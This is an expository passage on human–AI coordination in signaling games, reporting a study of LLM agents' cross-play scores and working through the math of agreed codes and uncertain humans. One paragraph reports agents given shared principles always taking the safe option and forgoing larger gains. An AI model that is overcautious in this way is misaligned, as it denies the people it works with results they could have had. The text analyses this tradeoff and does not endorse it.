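The flag game has no wall. If the robot draws no conclusion from the human's action, it guesses the likelier value of θ, so the human should always work. At b = 0.4 this fallback is safe but worth only 7, which is 3.6 below the optimum.

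### Language models and the light bulb

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, gave Cat and Dog and eight other small games to language models. The prompts explained that separately developed agents would play together and told the models to aim for a high cross-play score. In one version, each of five models wrote programs that covered both Alice's and Bob's roles. Hayler and colleagues then paired one program's Alice with another's Bob:

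| Pairing in Cat and Dog | Without shared principles | With shared principles |
|---|---|---|
| Both roles from one program | 9.75 | 5.50 |
| Two programs by the same model | 2.41 | 4.55 |
| Programs by different models | −0.51 | 4.46 |

Without the principles, programs by different models did worse than if Alice had ended the game for a payoff of 1. The models took the wall into account but avoided the penalty attached to it, and used codes they treated as natural. Some matched "cat" with "on" by pairing the words in alphabetical order, although they wrongly put "on" before "off". Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, which made "off" mean cat. The alphabetical code also depends on the language, since *Hund* comes before *Katze* in German.

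Models that chose each move directly made similar mistakes. As Alice, Gemini 3 Pro recognized that any code for the light was arbitrary, then used "on" for cat anyway. As Bob, GPT-5.2 took "on" to mean dog. The models did worse when told that they were playing with an identical copy. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned the light on for either animal.

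More capable models didn't reliably do better. The small Qwen3-14B usually removed the wall, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did much worse. Of the newer models in the study, GPT-5.6 Sol removed it in 11% of trials at its highest reasoning setting. Claude Opus 5 went from 0% at its lowest setting to 74% at its highest.

In two versions of another small game, a unique optimum was neither necessary nor sufficient for coordination. The original has a single best code, worth 10, yet programs by different models averaged only 6.48. The modified version has two equally good codes and a safe option worth 8, and the programs averaged 9.53. Alphabetical order explains both results, because it led all the models to the same code in the modified game but to an inferior one in the original. The same could happen with people in the flag game. Many would probably expect a raised flag to mean 1,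 which would help them at b = 1/2. But at b = 0.6 the optimal code is the opposite, and a person who still reads a raised flag as 1 while the robot follows the theory gets almost nothing.

Hayler and colleagues added the shared principles, a short text, to every model's prompt. The principles were to avoid any signaling code that an equivalent code could replace, and any division of roles that the players could swap. When four models chose their own moves in Cat and Dog with this text, every pairing scored 5 in each of its five games. Without it, the averages ranged from −1 to 7. Examples of good coordination in other games helped much less than the principles.

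The principles can also make agents too cautious. In a ten-round game related to Cat and Dog, players can accept a loss in an early round to reveal the answer, learn from it what a signal means, and use that signal in later rounds. Without the principles, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.80 with itself and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.71. With them, both took the safe option every time and scored 50. Hayler and colleagues consider excessive caution the lesser fault. That seems right for a single round with a stranger, but over ten rounds the later gains can be several times the early loss.

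### Agreeing on a code, or doubting it

The simplest remedy is to agree on the code beforehand. One line in the robot's manual, "a flag means 1", raises the payoff at b = 1/2 from 6 to 10.5. Some people won't read it, but if a fraction c of users follow the manual and the rest always work, the average payoff is 6 + 4.5c, which is never below 6. Reversing the code does much more harm than ignoring the manual. If everyone who doesn't follow the manual reverses the code, the average is 0.5 + 10c, so the manual helps only if c is above 0.55. A manual is also harder to write for a long game, where the prescribed rule may change at every step with the robot's belief.

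The noisy-human model described earlier gives every action a positive probability, so the robot's belief is always defined. It also keeps the robot from overreacting to one slip. But it treats slips as independent, and someone who uses the wrong code uses it every time. Suppose b = 1/2, the human can signal three times before the robot guesses, and the robot expects "flag on 1" with a 10% chance of error each time. If θ is 0 and she flags three times using the reverse code, the odds on θ = 1 rise by a factor of 9 with each flag, and the robot ends up 99.9% sure that θ is 1.

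The robot can do better by treating her code as a second unknown that stays fixed, like θ. If it gives the expected code a probability of 0.9 and the reverse code 0.1, three flags raise its belief in θ = 1 only to about 0.90, and more flags wouldn't raise it further. The robot still guesses wrong here, but it would have a reason to ask a question or wait if it could.

A robot with this kind of doubt chooses a best reply to the people it expects to meet, as the Minecraft assistant of Laidlaw and colleagues does, instead of playing its half of an optimal pair. Its payoff then depends on what those people do. If 80% of users flag on 1, 10% flag on 0 and 10% always work, the best reply at b = 1/2 is still "flag means 1", and it averages 9.05. The coordinator's calculation gives 10.5 for the same robot. Calculating the 9.05 requires data on how people use the flag.
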